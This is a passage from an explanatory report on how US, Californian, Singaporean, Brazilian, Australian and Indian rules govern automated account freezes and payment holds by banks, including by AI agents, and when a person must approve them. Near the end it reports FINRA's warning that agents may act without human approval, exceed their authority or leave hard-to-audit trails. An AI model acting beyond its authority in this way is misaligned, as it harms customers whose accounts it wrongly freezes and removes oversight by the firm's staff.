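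The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It therefore covers a bank's scoring model but not an agent that reads the score and decides to freeze the account. Bank of America's filter would probably have been excluded too. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

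The guidance is only advice, even for scoring models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following it. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering.

*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. Qasim similarly says that federal agencies supervise agents through broad principles. An examiner could still object to an agent that freezes accounts recklessly, but would have no specific standard to cite.

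### California's exemption for bank data

California has rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply when software makes a significant decision without human involvement, including whether to provide or deny a bank account or a money transfer. The business must notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and let them opt out. The business can refuse opt-outs if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

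The definition of human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An analyst who approves account freezes without doing that analysis wouldn't meet it.

Most bank customers won't benefit from the rules, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes nearly everything a bank knows about someone's personal account. Because the law exempts the data rather than the bank itself, the rules may still apply to a self-employed plumber's business account, which the federal Act doesn't cover. Even then, a bank could argue that a temporary freeze isn't a denial of service.

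### How much deterrence remains

The CFPB has far less capacity to bring another case like the one against Bank of America. In April 2025 its leadership planned to halve the number of examinations, and in July Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half.

Orrick's *CFPB terminates four consent orders against national banks, one against lender* (2025) reports that the bureau found the banks had met their obligations, including the bank penalised over unemployment benefit cards. The terminations are therefore weaker evidence of leniency than they may seem.

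The unfairness ban remains in force, and the CFPB generally has three years from discovering a violation to sue, so a more active bureau could later sue a bank that wrongly freezes accounts in 2026. State attorneys general can enforce the ban against state-chartered banks. They can enforce the CFPB's regulations, but not the ban itself, against national banks, which include most of the largest banks.

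Customers can sue over violations of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, but not under the federal ban. In a class action, damages beyond customers' actual losses are capped at $500,000 or 1 per cent of the bank's net worth, whichever is lower. $500,000 spread over 188,000 wrongly refused reports would be less than $3 each. Damages for actual losses have no such cap, and a court can triple them if the bank didn't investigate in good faith. But many account agreements send disputes to private arbitration, which makes class actions harder.

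Banks therefore still have a strong reason to investigate reported thefts. When software freezes an account and nobody has reported a theft, the customer has fewer options, so the bank risks less from a wrongful freeze.

### Countries that order or permit automatic restrictions

Singapore, Brazil, Australia and India have rules written specifically to stop fraudulent payments or the movement of stolen money. The table compares each country's main restriction.

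| Country | Trigger | Maximum duration | Notice | Challenge | Must a person approve first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day | Usually 24 hours | Immediately | Complaint to the bank, then a disputes centre | No |
| Brazil | The receiving bank suspects fraud in a Pix payment | 72 hours | When the hold starts | The bank's own review, then a complaint | No |
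| Australia | Reasonable grounds to suspect a scam | No fixed limit, but legal protection ends after 28 days | Left mainly to detailed codes | Complaint to the bank, then an ombudsman | No |
| India, by July 2027 | A high degree of suspicion | About 45 days, or longer if doubts remain | Promptly | Explanation within seven days, or a complaint | Yes, at a higher level |

### Singapore's 24-hour hold

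In Singapore, an account counts as rapidly drained if more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves it within a day, according to Tham (2024) in *Banks and telcos to be accountable to victims of scams*. If a customer with S$60,000 sends S$20,000 in the morning and S$15,000 in the afternoon, the second payment brings the total to S$35,000, which is more than half the balance. The bank can then either block that payment until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and hold it for 24 hours, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024).

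The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) describes how seven large banks apply this to personal accounts. A held payment goes through automatically after 24 hours, and the customer earns interest in the meantime. Customers can't approve a payee in advance, because a scammer could persuade them to do so. Regular payments and bills to recognised companies are exempt, but a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank may not be, since the sending bank can't see who owns that account.

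The bank sends the notice through the same app or website that the customer used for the payment, so an intruder who controls the app would see it too. The payment goes through unless the account owner objects within 24 hours, which is not much longer than the 20 or so hours that Thai victims took on average to report a scam.

A criminal who knows the threshold can also take slightly less than half the balance. The banks run other checks for such cases and for smaller accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. They chose S$50,000 partly because a lower figure would have produced more false alerts.

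The duty comes from official guidelines on sharing losses from phishing scams. These aren't legislation, but a bank that neglects its duties under them is expected to bear the customer's loss. MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the country's central bank and financial regulator, acknowledges that a substantial number of flagged payments prove legitimate and that customers made the transfers themselves in 79 per cent of scam cases in the first half of 2025. A day's delay gives some of these victims time to reconsider, even though the framework mainly covers unauthorised payments.

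Under the Protection from Scams Act, a police officer can order banks to restrict the accounts of a victim who still insists on paying. An order initially lasts up to 30 days, and the customer can appeal to the police commissioner. Software can impose only the short restriction.

### Brazil's precautionary hold

In Brazil, a bank that receives a suspicious Pix payment can hold the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates. Banco Central do Brasil's guide to Pix refunds, *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, leaves each bank to define what counts as suspicious. Because banks have so little time to assess an instant payment, the guide recommends that they periodically check their customers' fraud records and automatically hold payments to customers with many fraud markers.

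The bank must tell the recipient about the hold. If it concludes that the payment was fraudulent, it returns the money and adds a fraud marker to the recipient's record. Otherwise, it releases the money and notifies the recipient again. The procedure has no separate appeal, but the recipient can send the full sum back at any point. An honest seller who can't wait three days can do this and ask the buyer to pay another way.

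A longer restriction can follow if the payer reports fraud, which the payer can do in an app without speaking to an employee. Once the central system notifies the recipient's bank, that bank must immediately block the disputed amount and has seven days to decide whether its customer committed fraud. The payer's bank then has up to 72 hours to request a refund. If the account holds too little, the recipient's bank must also block new deposits until the blocked funds reach the requested sum, so a street vendor could lose several days' takings.

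In Brazil, the block can't exceed the value of the disputed payment, which protects Brazilians better than South Koreans were protected against schemes in which criminals get someone's account frozen and demand money to release it. A recipient can contest a refund after the bank takes the money, and can also go to court.

The rules on liability encourage banks to side with the payer. A bank that rejects a fraud notification is liable for the refund if the fraud was real, but the guide sets no matching payment for a recipient whose money the bank wrongly blocked. Customers can't opt out, because banks must include these powers in their contracts and the guide tells them not to ask whether customers consent.

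From January 2027, Brazil will also delay some cryptocurrency transfers. Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 584* (2026) requires a company to wait 24 hours after a customer pays in money before sending cryptocurrency to a foreign firm or to a wallet that the customer controls. The wait applies to amounts above $10,000 a day and to smaller sums that the company considers risky. The company must tell the customer about the wait and may end it early only if it documents its reasons, whereas most rules require reasons for restricting money.

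### Australia's 28 days of protection

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. It is meant to cover industries including banking, telecommunications and digital platforms. The Act sets general duties and leaves the detail to codes for each industry. Maximum penalties exceed A$50 million.

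The duty to disrupt applies once a company has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam. A bank might then hold a payment or block an account while it investigates. The Act protects the bank from lawsuits over these actions for up to 28 days, if it acts in good faith and in proportion to the suspected scam. The bank must also promptly reverse the restriction if it finds no scam. A restriction longer than 28 days isn't automatically illegal, but the bank loses this protection.

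These conditions do not require a person to approve the restriction. Proportionality could still rule out a crude automatic freeze. For example, if software froze someone's wages over one doubtful £500 payment that a hold would have stopped, the bank might lose its protection from the first day. Customers can complain to the bank and then to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an independent ombudsman.

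### India's turn away from automatic freezes

India's rules changed considerably between the draft and the final version. In August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, to write a standard procedure for holding money linked to mule accounts. According to TaxTMI, the RBI had told a court before the order that it had no specific instruction on freezing accounts beyond its rules on checking customers' identities.

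The September draft would have suited automatic systems. *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (Panda, 2026) reports that banks would have had to immediately hold any suspected mule transaction of 1,000 rupees or more (roughly the price of a restaurant meal) that their monitoring software flagged. The draft counted AI tools as monitoring software. At the precision levels calculated earlier, most of those holds could have affected innocent people.

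The final rules of 27 November 2026 require both a high degree of suspicion and approval at an appropriately higher level of the bank, according to *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026). They also warn banks against mechanically freezing whole accounts. Banks can still use software to find suspicious cases. *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (Varier) reports that they must adopt suitable technology for this while limiting the number of genuine transactions it flags. But an AI agent that froze a suspected mule account without human approval would almost certainly break the approval rule.

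Mint's *RBI issues new rules for banks to freeze suspicious accounts* describes the timetable for a hold. The bank must promptly tell the customer the reason for the hold and how to contact a responsible officer. The customer has seven days to explain the transaction, and the bank then has seven days to decide. If the bank isn't satisfied, it reports the case to the police. Unless there is a valid order to continue the hold, the bank must lift it on the 31st day after that report, which is about 45 days after the hold began, compared with the 60 days allowed in the draft rules.

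That limit has a large exception, because the bank can keep the hold if it is still dissatisfied after its own further checks. Customers can complain to a designated officer, but the bank has 30 days to resolve the complaint. An innocent customer may have missed a month's rent by then.

Some banks will need to change existing systems before the rules take effect, no later than 1 July 2027. In *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors* (Singh, 2026), a business challenged UCO Bank's automatic restrictions. According to the business, the bank's April 2026 circular provided for blocking outgoing payments in real time merely because an account had exceeded an internal limit. Such a block would be hard to reconcile with the new requirement for a high degree of suspicion.

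The approval rule also has a drawback. Gupta points out that a small cooperative bank can't run a fraud desk around the clock as a large one can. If nobody senior is available on a Friday night, the stolen money may be gone before anyone can approve the hold. The rules would protect both groups of customers better if they let software impose a hold of a few hours while the bank found someone to approve it.

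### Advice on AI agents

None of these national rules was written for AI agents. Advice on agents is more specific, but a bank can usually depart from it without breaking the law.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its possible impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Systems with higher ratings would need stronger controls, including human oversight. An agent that freezes accounts would surely rate highly on impact, and on reliance too if nobody reviewed its decisions. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risks.

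Singapore's technology regulator published a voluntary framework for agents in all industries in January 2026. It recommends restricting what an agent can access and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. Whether a bank would need human approval to freeze an account depends on how it interprets "irreversible". If the word covers lasting effects on the customer, such as an eviction, a long freeze would need approval, but a four-hour hold usually wouldn't.

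The Financial Stability Board, a group of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, has also published sound practices for adopting AI. The Board cannot impose rules on banks. Qasim cites its report as an example of the broad principles that American supervisors use.

FINRA's annual oversight report, published in December 2025, warns brokerage firms that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or leave a trail of steps that is hard to audit. It suggests that firms track agents' actions, limit what they can do and decide where a person should be involved. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's rule on holds for older customers is binding. That rule lets only named categories of staff decide on these holds, so a brokerage firm couldn't hand the decision to an agent even if it followed all the report's advice.
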